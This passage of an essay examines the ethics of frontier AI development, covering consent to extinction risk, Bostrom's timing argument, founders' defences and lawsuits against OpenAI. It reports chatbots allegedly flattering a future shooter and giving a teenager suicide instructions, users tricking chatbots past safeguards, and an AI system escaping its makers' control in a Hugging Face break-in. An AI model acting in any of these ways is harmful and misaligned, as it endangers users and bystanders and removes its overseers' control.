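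In 2025 Häggström accepted this and concluded that the medical idea of consent is a poor fit for large engineering projects. He called instead for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject well. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he wrote that consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also described his earlier paper as insisting on informed consent, which is a stronger demand than he made there.

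No existing institution could hold such a vote. American voters could at most consent for Americans, and even a world majority might not be entitled to risk the lives of a minority that objects. Developers also can't treat the popularity of their products as consent, because asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't mean agreeing to the next training run, and people who refuse to use chatbots are in just as much danger.

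A defender could appeal to hypothetical consent and say that people would agree if they understood what was on offer. Häggström doubts this. He guesses that the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would answer that you must be out of your mind, though a very sick person might answer differently. The polls he cites suggest that most people in Western countries want to slow the AI race down, so a developer who relies on hypothetical consent would have to explain why better-informed people would agree to the risk.

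Frontier AI clearly fails the consent test at present. So did the first cars and power stations, and few people now think it was wrong to build them. A lack of consent therefore doesn't make every risk wrong to impose, but it seems to matter more as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to reverse. Allowing cars was reversible, for example, because a town that regretted it could ban them again.

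### Who decides, who gains and who is in danger

Hansson answers the paralysis problem differently. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each is better off than if none of them could drive.

Frontier AI is much harder to describe this way. Hardly anyone can impose a comparable risk on OpenAI in return. People get useful tools and perhaps better medicine, but founders and investors also stand to gain fortunes and influence that the rest of the population won't share. A government could make the exchange fairer by spreading the gains or making companies pay for safety research, but compensation would be no help after the worst outcome.

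Founders can fairly point out that they would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful that a factory owner living upwind of the smoke lacks. But a drunk driver also risks his own life, and we don't think this gives him a right to endanger other people on the road. Binder's result suggests that a person risking their own life for a very large prize may accept worse odds than others would want.

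For any risk, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) ask who decides, who benefits and who is exposed. Sometimes one person holds all three roles, as when a climber decides to climb alone. In other cases the decision-maker runs a risk for somebody else's benefit, or a regulator allocates risks and benefits among other people. When the decision-maker benefits and someone else is exposed, economists call it a negative externality. The decision-maker then has a reason to take too many risks.

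A frontier developer stands in several of these relationships at once. It decides for its customers, who both benefit and face the danger. A farmer who never goes online also faces the danger but gets only whatever benefits eventually reach the farm, which looks more like a negative externality. The developer's staff are in danger too, so no single label fits a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

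Being exposed to someone else's decisions becomes domination when that person has arbitrary power over you. Following Maheshwari and Nyholm, Douglas and colleagues look for dependence, a difference in power and a lack of effective rules limiting what the decision-maker may do. In their example of self-driving taxis, passengers choose to ride and the company answers to them, but pedestrians and other drivers never chose to be exposed to the cars. Traffic law limits what the company may do, but beyond that these people can do little except campaign for a ban. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the company dominates them, even if its cars never hit anyone.

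By the same reasoning, frontier developers dominate most of the world. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules about which models the company may release, but OpenAI wrote those rules and has already revised them. Rules that a company can rewrite do little to limit its power. Outside law could limit it more, though an American law would leave people elsewhere dependent on American politics. Developers aren't unique, since elected governments also dominate foreigners in this sense, for example through nuclear weapons, but developers have even less of a mandate.

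The domination test is about who controls the decision, which is also its weakness. A foolish gamble could pass if voters and regulators approved it under clear rules, and a tiny risk could fail if nobody had authority over the person who took it. The test can show that a company shouldn't be deciding alone, but we would still need to look at the probabilities and benefits to know whether the decision was good.

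### The deaths that delay would cause

The best defence of running the risk is that people will also die if we wait. Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI, now compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality. People routinely accept a chance of dying on the operating table in return for more years of healthy life, and he thinks critics who talk about Russian roulette forget that the patient will die without the operation.

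In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. He assumes that if a launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to about 33% (1 − 40/60) if success added only 20 years.

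Bostrom also considers waiting while research makes the launch safer, since a choice between now and never is artificial. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best policy under his formula is to wait until the risk falls to about 19% and then launch. At that point, another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but deaths during that year would fully offset the benefit. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is a little over nine years.

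That 19% depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, a rate of just under 0.8%. Using that rate in the same formula, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. For long delays, the threshold would be between 6% and 19%, because the people alive today become more likely to die as they age. If the risk is 1%, though, launching immediately is the best choice under the formula at either death rate.

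In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best option is usually a short pause late in development. He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly, so he advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps stopping for some months or a few years before full deployment. He also notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. This makes the fairness test less one-sided than it looked, provided that the treatments would reach the people who need them.

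He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He also says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", which leaves out that caution. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and people in his position have an obvious reason to welcome an argument like this.

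### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, and says he is leaving future generations for later work. Häggström finds this infuriating because Bostrom is known for stressing the importance of the far future. He thinks it allows Bostrom to argue for haste and then, if challenged, to say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Working out what a view implies is legitimate philosophy, but the omission matters a great deal here because a year's delay would barely affect future people, while extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Bostrom's analysis also leaves out living people's concern for their descendants and for humanity's survival.

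Häggström also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Some readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly objected that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that somebody can still work out the odds to help them choose. That's a fair defence of the calculation. But the AI case is like an operation that would kill everyone in the hospital if it failed, including the visitors, and Bostrom's answer doesn't justify a developer launching without asking.

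Defenders reply, with good reason, that nobody consents to delay either. If most people vote to wait ten years, a cancer patient who would gladly have taken the risk dies without any real choice. Anyone applying the consent test therefore can't simply treat waiting as the neutral option.

However, most people see a difference between killing someone and failing to save them. A company that builds superintelligence and loses control of it kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a company that decides against building it leaves a cancer patient with the disease they already had. The patient has some claim to help, but probably not to a treatment that doesn't exist yet and might kill everyone else. The difference is smaller when a government stops other people from working on a cure, because blocking a rescue is worse than not attempting one. The harm from delay is therefore a stronger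 objection to a ban than to a developer's own decision to hold back.

The surgery argument also assumes that only superintelligence can provide the life-saving treatments. Bostrom concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments from more limited AI, or from ordinary research, could push the best launch date back considerably. A developer who wants to hurry for the sake of the dying should therefore be able to explain why a safer system couldn't help them.

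On expected value, a 1% risk could be worth taking if the promised medical benefits are real and only people alive today count. A risk as large as the one Amodei has mentioned would be much harder to justify. Either way, one company would be choosing for people who can't refuse and have no effective control over it. The deaths that delay would cause are a strong reason for the world to decide soon, but they don't give a developer the authority to decide for everyone else.

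## Do the founders' defences work?

Acting without the authority to decide for everyone isn't always wrong. A passenger who grabs the wheel of a runaway bus has no authority to drive it, but the other passengers will probably be grateful. Founders of AI companies often describe their own position in similar terms. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what they knew about the danger when they started, and on whether AI development was already out of control before they joined it.

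### What the founders knew

Elon Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December, they founded OpenAI with several others. Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, and said that October that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In March 2023 Musk signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced a new company, xAI, to build them.

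Amodei has written the most about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled that he was already working on AI safety in 2016 and faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers didn't intend, "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He denied that theory alone shows that it is inevitable or even probable, and thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully.

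After saying such things, a founder can't claim that he never considered the possibility of catastrophe. The charge against him would be recklessness, as with the mechanic who saw the worn brake pads and signed anyway. A person who sees a danger to others and goes ahead has decided how much their safety matters to him, so he is more to blame than a person who overlooks the danger.

A warning in 2015 about machines that didn't yet exist doesn't show that a founder knew a particular test in July 2026 would go wrong. Recklessness also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, so a founder can admit that the risk is substantial and still argue that he has good reason to take it.

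It would also be perverse to blame a founder more for warning the public than for keeping the same fears private. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. An executive who lies about the risks knows as much about them as one who speaks up, and has also deceived people.

### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on training new models, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first"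 because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time senior people still at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, though he believed it was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

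Coxon's posts are better evidence of what people inside these companies believe than of misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and in the interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would have to. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that is not based on any experiment.

For blame, though, the belief matters even if it is mistaken. A man who fires a gun at someone, thinking there is one chance in ten that it is loaded, is reckless even if the gun is empty. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he is still angry that people who think they can are building them. He goes too far when he writes that Hubinger and Marks declared they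 had "no interest in stopping", since neither says so in the posts he quotes. Marks did say that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

### Someone else would build it

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Amodei made the same claim in January 2026, writing that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He thought the method for building it was too simple, and its financial and military value too great, for anyone to hold it back. He also thought authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped.

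The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. People who say their actions make no difference may mean that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered them with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. So each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, and they tell themselves that nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

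But someone can also say "it makes no difference" because another person would do the same thing in their place, as when a scientist turns down a job in weapons research and a colleague accepts it. Glover took this version more seriously. If the results would be identical, anyone who judges acts only by their results has no reason to refuse. He thought the results are identical less often than people suppose, because the choice has side effects. For example, refusing may encourage others to refuse, and accepting helps make the work respectable. He also discussed people who refuse on principle, as in Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, "but not through me". The worry is that they care more about their own moral purity than about other people.

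The results are not identical with AI, since "nearly as fast" still means some delay. Amodei said in September 2026 that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up*, 2026). If so, a delay of several months would matter a good deal, and a leading company might bring one about by staying out of the race.

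What others will do also depends partly on what each company does, so a founder who says he must race because his rivals are racing gives them the same reason to race. In January Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially. By September he was calling for a slower pace, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that heads of other large AI companies had joined him. The argument for racing is stronger when the rivals are countries that wouldn't join any agreement, though its strength then depends on how far behind they are.

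The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects the whole approach in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people are accountable for harm they intentionally take part in causing together, whether or not their own part made a difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew's bombs affected the outcome. We judge ordinary crime the same way, and blame a getaway driver even if the gang had a spare driver.

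Complicity applies well to people inside one AI company, because they knowingly work on a shared project. It applies less well to rival companies, which are trying to beat one another and don't want a catastrophe. It also assumes that the project is wrong, which founders dispute. Still, Kutz's argument shows that replaceability isn't a complete excuse. If a project is wrong, people who join it bear some blame even if others would have carried it out anyway and refusing might have done little good.

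### It is better in careful hands

Amodei's main defence is that much of the danger from AI depends on "the choices made by the people who build it". For example, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether its makers keep control of it depends on how they train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic set out to prove that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

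The claim that it matters a great deal who builds AI is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would build it anyway. If it matters who builds AI, then joining the race makes a difference, which could be for the worse.

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he refuses it, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. If only results count, George should take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this reasoning ignores what it would mean for George to spend his life on something he believes is wrong. Anthropic's defence is weaker than George's in one respect, because George could limit the harm by working slowly, whereas Anthropic can influence frontier AI only by staying near the front.

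A careful company can therefore increase the total risk of catastrophe even if it makes each project safer. Suppose reliable safety methods will take ten years to develop, and until then every project to build a more powerful system carries some risk of catastrophe. If the careful company stays out, its rivals complete five projects in those ten years, each with a 4% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18.5%.

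Now suppose the careful company joins. Its methods and example reduce the average risk to 3% per project, but it competes well and everyone hurries to keep up. With six projects in the ten years, the total risk falls to 16.7% (1 − 0.97^6). With seven it rises to 19.2%, and with ten to 26.3%, although every project is safer than before. For small risks, the total rises roughly when the number of projects grows by a larger factor than the risk of each one shrinks. Here, cutting the risk per project by a quarter offsets about a third more projects.

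A defender might reply that the number of dangerous steps is fixed and a race only brings them sooner. The race would still do harm by leaving less time for safety research. Suppose a careless company would build the only dangerous system in ten years, with a 20% risk. A careful company has an even chance of building it first and would halve the risk if it did, so its entry cuts the average risk to 15%. But suppose also that each year it takes off the race multiplies the risk by 1.15. The risk is then 17.3% if the race is one year shorter, 19.8% if it is two years shorter, and 22.8% if it is three years shorter. The careful company therefore raises the risk above the original 20% if it shortens the race by more than about two years.

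The test is harder to pass on Amodei's own view of delay. One reading of "greatly reduce" is that two extra years would halve the risk, in which case the careful company breaks even at only about ten months.

Nobody knows the real values. In Anthropic's favour, it can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, and governments probably listen to it more than they would to an outsider. Some of its defenders also think a coordinated pause would become less likely if it stopped alone. Against it, Amodei wrote in January that AI was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress towards its next models, and rivals have to respond to that. The company also has a large financial reason to judge itself favourably. Nolan reported in September that it was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier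 Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The history of AI companies gives some reason to be suspicious of these defences. Altman helped found OpenAI as an alternative to Google, which had bought DeepMind. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-minded company. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI. These founders all thought the technology would be better in their own hands. They can't all have been right about who was careful, and each new company added another competitor.

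If joining lowers the total risk, the people in danger would probably want the careful company to join, and it's hard to say whom it has wronged. But a founder who relies on this defence should be able to say how much he thinks his company has sped up the race, and what evidence would persuade him to leave it. The defence also no longer holds if the company stops being careful. Coxon worried that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

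### The benefits, and the request for rules

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Benefits that large may justify some risk, but only the risk needed to get them. Newport argues that most of what people want from AI doesn't require agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and no safeguards. He thinks companies could give up such agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue. He probably underrates the case for testing what a model can do at full strength, but a founder who appeals to cures for disease still has to show that they depend on the system that creates the danger.

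Founders also point out that they have asked governments for rules. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that government regulation would be critical. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

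Founders who call for rules while continuing to build AI aren't necessarily hypocrites. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed. A factory owner who would go bankrupt if he alone installed filters can honestly campaign for a law that makes everyone install them.

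The excuse covers only precautions that are useless or ruinous unless everyone takes them. A company can lock down a test environment or stop a run after an alarm whatever its competitors do, so the excuse doesn't apply to those precautions. It also doesn't help a company that resists rules when they are proposed. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's proposed AI safety law, SB 1047, saying that such rules should come from the federal government, while Musk supported it. A company can reasonably object to a badly drafted bill, but each objection makes its general request for regulation less credible.

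### Other people's choices

OpenAI has said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone — must ultimately determine the rules", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a sound view about who should decide, but it doesn't entitle a company to do whatever governments have failed to forbid. Governments learn much of what they know about frontier systems from the companies, usually later than the companies do, and their failure to act doesn't remove the duties of companies that already knew about the risks.

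The defence that other people chose to do the harm works better when those people are users. Lawyers and philosophers have long held that someone who freely and deliberately does harm bears most of the responsibility for it, and that those who only made it possible bear less. A user who tricks a chatbot into helping with a poisoning is therefore the main culprit. But there is an exception for people whose job was to guard against that act. A house-sitter who leaves the front door open can't put all the blame on the burglar. Developers who advertise their safeguards have taken on such a job. And if an AI system escapes its makers' control, as in the Hugging Face attack, there may be no user to blame.

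### Founder, researcher, engineer, investor

None of these defences clears everyone at a company, but they don't all fail for the same people. Blame should vary with how much control a person had, what they knew and how easily they could have left.

| | Control | Knowledge | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder in charge | Sets the aims, the budget and the pace | Has often studied the danger for years and can demand any report | Can afford to go, though the company may carry on |
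| Senior researcher | Chooses lines of research and is hard to replace | Understands the systems best | Has many other offers, but may forfeit shares |
| Junior engineer | Carries out assigned work | Sees one part, but can read the founder's warnings | Can usually find other work, though debts or a visa may make it hard |
| Investor | Supplies money and sometimes sits on the board | Depends on what the company discloses | Can refuse to invest again, and may be able to sell |

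If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, then the people who know most about the risks also have the most control over them, and so bear the most blame. Founders who run their companies have the weakest excuses. Senior researchers have only slightly better ones, because a company can't easily replace the few people who know how to train its best models. When one of them leaves, "someone else would do it" may be false for quite a while.

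A junior engineer can more plausibly claim to be replaceable than a founder can, but also has less to lose by leaving. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Few people in other industries could leave a job so comfortably. An engineer who supports a family, or whose right to stay in the country depends on the job, has a much better excuse for staying.

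Control varies most among investors. A venture capital firm that leads a funding round can bargain over safety before it invests. But Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes about AI, so many ordinary savers are exposed to AI through their pensions. They have almost no control and deserve little blame.

Erik Persson and Maria Hedlund consider the related question of who should steer AI in a good direction from now on. They borrow five principles from the climate change debate. Responsibility might go to those who would use it most effectively, to everyone equally, to those who deserve it, to those with the most at stake, or to those most able to act. People usually deserve responsibility because of what they have already done, but Persson and Hedlund extend this principle to people whose work creates risks, who would deserve more responsibility before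 any harm occurs. The principles of desert and ability then both favour giving responsibility to companies and the people who work in them.

They also insist that responsibility has to come with influence, since it makes little sense to give someone a duty but no say. In an AI company, this means that on-call engineers can be held responsible for a dangerous run only if they have the power to stop it. But this link becomes dangerous if the most able people take on the most responsibility, because they gain more influence when they already have plenty. A founder who says that his company must build superintelligence because it is the best qualified is claiming a great deal of power as well as a duty.

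### Should people shun AI workers?

In a 2025 online forum thread, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people who fear extinction from AI should say openly that those building it are evil. He wanted AI workers to be "criticized, stigmatized, ostracized, and punished", and then offered a way back if they blew the whistle on their employers. Part of his reasoning was that people usually morally judge other people, not just actions or social forces such as runaway competition. He concluded that if you say a company is risking your children's lives but stay friends with its staff, nobody will believe you mean it.

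One participant agreed that the work was evil but objected to calling everyone who does it evil. He argued that doing so ends conversations and makes it harder for those people to change their minds gradually. Miller replied that a decade of polite conversation had failed, and that critics should polarise while they still had some influence.

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable thought most of his peers ranged from morally unremarkable to deeply principled. He would condemn only particular acts, such as breaking commitments or hiding one's real beliefs to win favour. Miller called this special pleading, saying that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The employee answered that you can't judge people's characters by consequences they don't expect, but he accepted that a charge of negligence or wilful ignorance could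 be reasonable. He also thought there was about a 25% chance that his own work was a horrible mistake. That's an honest admission, but most of the harm would fall on other people if he turned out to be wrong.

An alignment researcher at OpenAI said the campaign wouldn't work on him. Others in the thread had brought up Adolf Eichmann, and he found such comparisons abhorrent, partly because the Holocaust had killed much of his extended family. He also thought radicals often delay the causes they support.

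Miller is right that moral criticism has to reach individuals at some point, because a company acts only through its staff. But his label applies equally to a founder who sets the pace and a new engineer who fixes bugs, though they have very different amounts of control. Stigma also works best on people with a conscience. If it drives out the staff who worry most, the company keeps building with fewer critics inside it. That might be worth it if the loss of talent slowed the company down, and losing senior researchers is more likely to do that than losing juniors.

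Coxon's resignation offers a little evidence for a milder approach. He accused two companies of gambling with everyone's lives without calling his colleagues evil, and some of the most senior colleagues said he was right. But they kept their jobs, so Miller could fairly answer that agreeing took no sacrifice. paddo makes the same complaint about Amodei, writing that his agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

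## When must an AI company pay for the harm its systems cause?

By late 2026 OpenAI was defending dozens of lawsuits, many from people who say that its chatbot, ChatGPT, helped to cause a death or a mental breakdown. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge combined 12 of these cases into one proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over. On 14 October eight states also sued. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, that it didn't deliver, though Iowa also objects to the company's testing of autonomous agents.

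No court seems to have decided yet whether OpenAI must pay in any of these cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families in San Francisco do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let another case, about a man who killed his mother, go ahead. The judge decided only that a similar case in state court was no reason to stop it.

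These harms are far smaller than the catastrophes that founders warn about. But to decide these cases, judges will have to settle what a developer owes to strangers and how the law classifies an AI system, and their answers will matter if AI causes greater harm.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that over several months Ikner had hundreds of chats with ChatGPT about his loneliness, suicide, past school shootings, the guns in photographs he uploaded, and how many victims it takes for a shooting to make national news. He allegedly asked when the student union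 was busiest, and ChatGPT answered between 11:30 and 1:30 on weekdays, a period that includes the time the shooting began, about 11:57.

At least two others have sued over the same attack. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports a suit by Reese Gourley, a survivor. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) names both the company and Sam Altman as defendants.

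In a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it carelessly breached that duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Nobody disputes that the law compensates losses from a death, so the argument is about duty, breach and causation.

### Did OpenAI owe the victims anything?

American law generally requires people to take care not to endanger others, but it doesn't require them to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The two sides therefore disagree about whether OpenAI created the danger. Joshi says it did, because it released a product that kept helping a man whose messages would have alarmed "any thinking human". OpenAI describes itself as a bystander. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could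 not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

The bystander rule has exceptions. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held in *Tarasoff* that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist hears each patient in person, while a chatbot company would have to rely on software to search millions of conversations.

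Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are each planning an attack, and that the software flags 99% of them but also 0.1% of everyone else. It would catch 99 planners but also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. That's a strong argument against a duty to send every flagged conversation to the police, but a much weaker one against milder precautions, such as having the chatbot stop answering questions about guns and crowds from someone who keeps returning to school shootings.

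OpenAI's position is also harder to defend if its staff knew about a particular user. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the company acknowledged that it had banned the shooter's account the year before without telling the police. Victims and families sued in the United States, and *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss those cases too. Joshi doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's chats, because negligence covers what a company should have known. But a jury would probably find it easier to blame people who had seen the warning signs.

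### Was it careless?

The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless not to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a safeguard costs $1 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss, it prevents an average of $5 million in losses a year, and a reasonable company would pay for it. Joshi's complaint lists many safeguards that she thinks would pass such a test, including software that judges a user's intentions rather than single keywords, and human review of conversations that look dangerous.

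Negligence is much less useful to someone who thinks a company shouldn't have built its system at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court will consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way. If a developer does all the standard testing before a release and a criminal then gets round the safeguards, the developer probably won't be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

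This is a serious gap, because a company could follow every standard precaution and still take an enormous risk. Weil points out that Anthropic itself told California lawmakers in 2024 that "best practices" for AI safety were still a matter of original research.

### Does a user's crime break the chain?

Joshi also has to show that the shooting would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm, without ChatGPT. A harm can have several causes, so ChatGPT can be one even though the gunman is another.

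Parts of Joshi's own account make this difficult. She alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and the attacker went back for a pistol, so that advice seems to have hurt nobody. A student could also easily learn without a chatbot that a building full of restaurants is busy at lunchtime. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT only gave neutral information in answer to questions that didn't obviously suggest a plan to kill. This is persuasive about most of the questions taken one at a time, but Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built a chatbot that considered them together.

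Her more important allegation is that months of flattery and sympathy emboldened Ikner to act. If a jury believed that, ChatGPT would have contributed to the decision to attack, not just to the details. But it's hard to prove what Ikner would have thought without the chats, particularly if he was already fascinated by mass shootings.

Even if ChatGPT did make a difference, OpenAI can argue that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, so only the criminal should be legally responsible. Courts have often accepted this argument, but they usually reject it when the crime was the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a house-sitter leaves the front door open and a burglar walks in. So if OpenAI had a duty to build safeguards against users who plan violence, it can't escape liability just because a user planned violence. The dispute about causation then depends largely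 on the earlier dispute about duty.

The chain of causation is shorter when there is no criminal user, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The kind of loss Hugging Face suffered might be a bigger obstacle to a claim, because negligence law readily compensates injuries and property damage but often not purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation.

### The Raine case and defective products

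Claimants can also sue under product liability law. The manufacturer of a defective product can be liable for the injuries it causes even if nobody at the company was careless, and the person suing doesn't have to be the one who bought the product.

The best-known case of this kind against an AI developer concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* says he began using ChatGPT in September 2024 as a study aid. His parents allege that the chatbot later encouraged his suicide and gave him instructions. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nothing ended the conversations.

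Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on this test. The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and usually requires the claimant to describe a safer design the company could have used. The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that ChatGPT fails both tests.

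The consumer test suits the Raines' case quite well, since few parents would expect a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with their child. It is less clear what anyone expects from a chatbot when a future killer asks it about opening hours. Weighing risks against benefits is also difficult, because the answer that helps one murderer may help thousands of hunters, crime novelists and journalists. A claimant would do better to challenge how the system behaves over a long conversation than its single answers.

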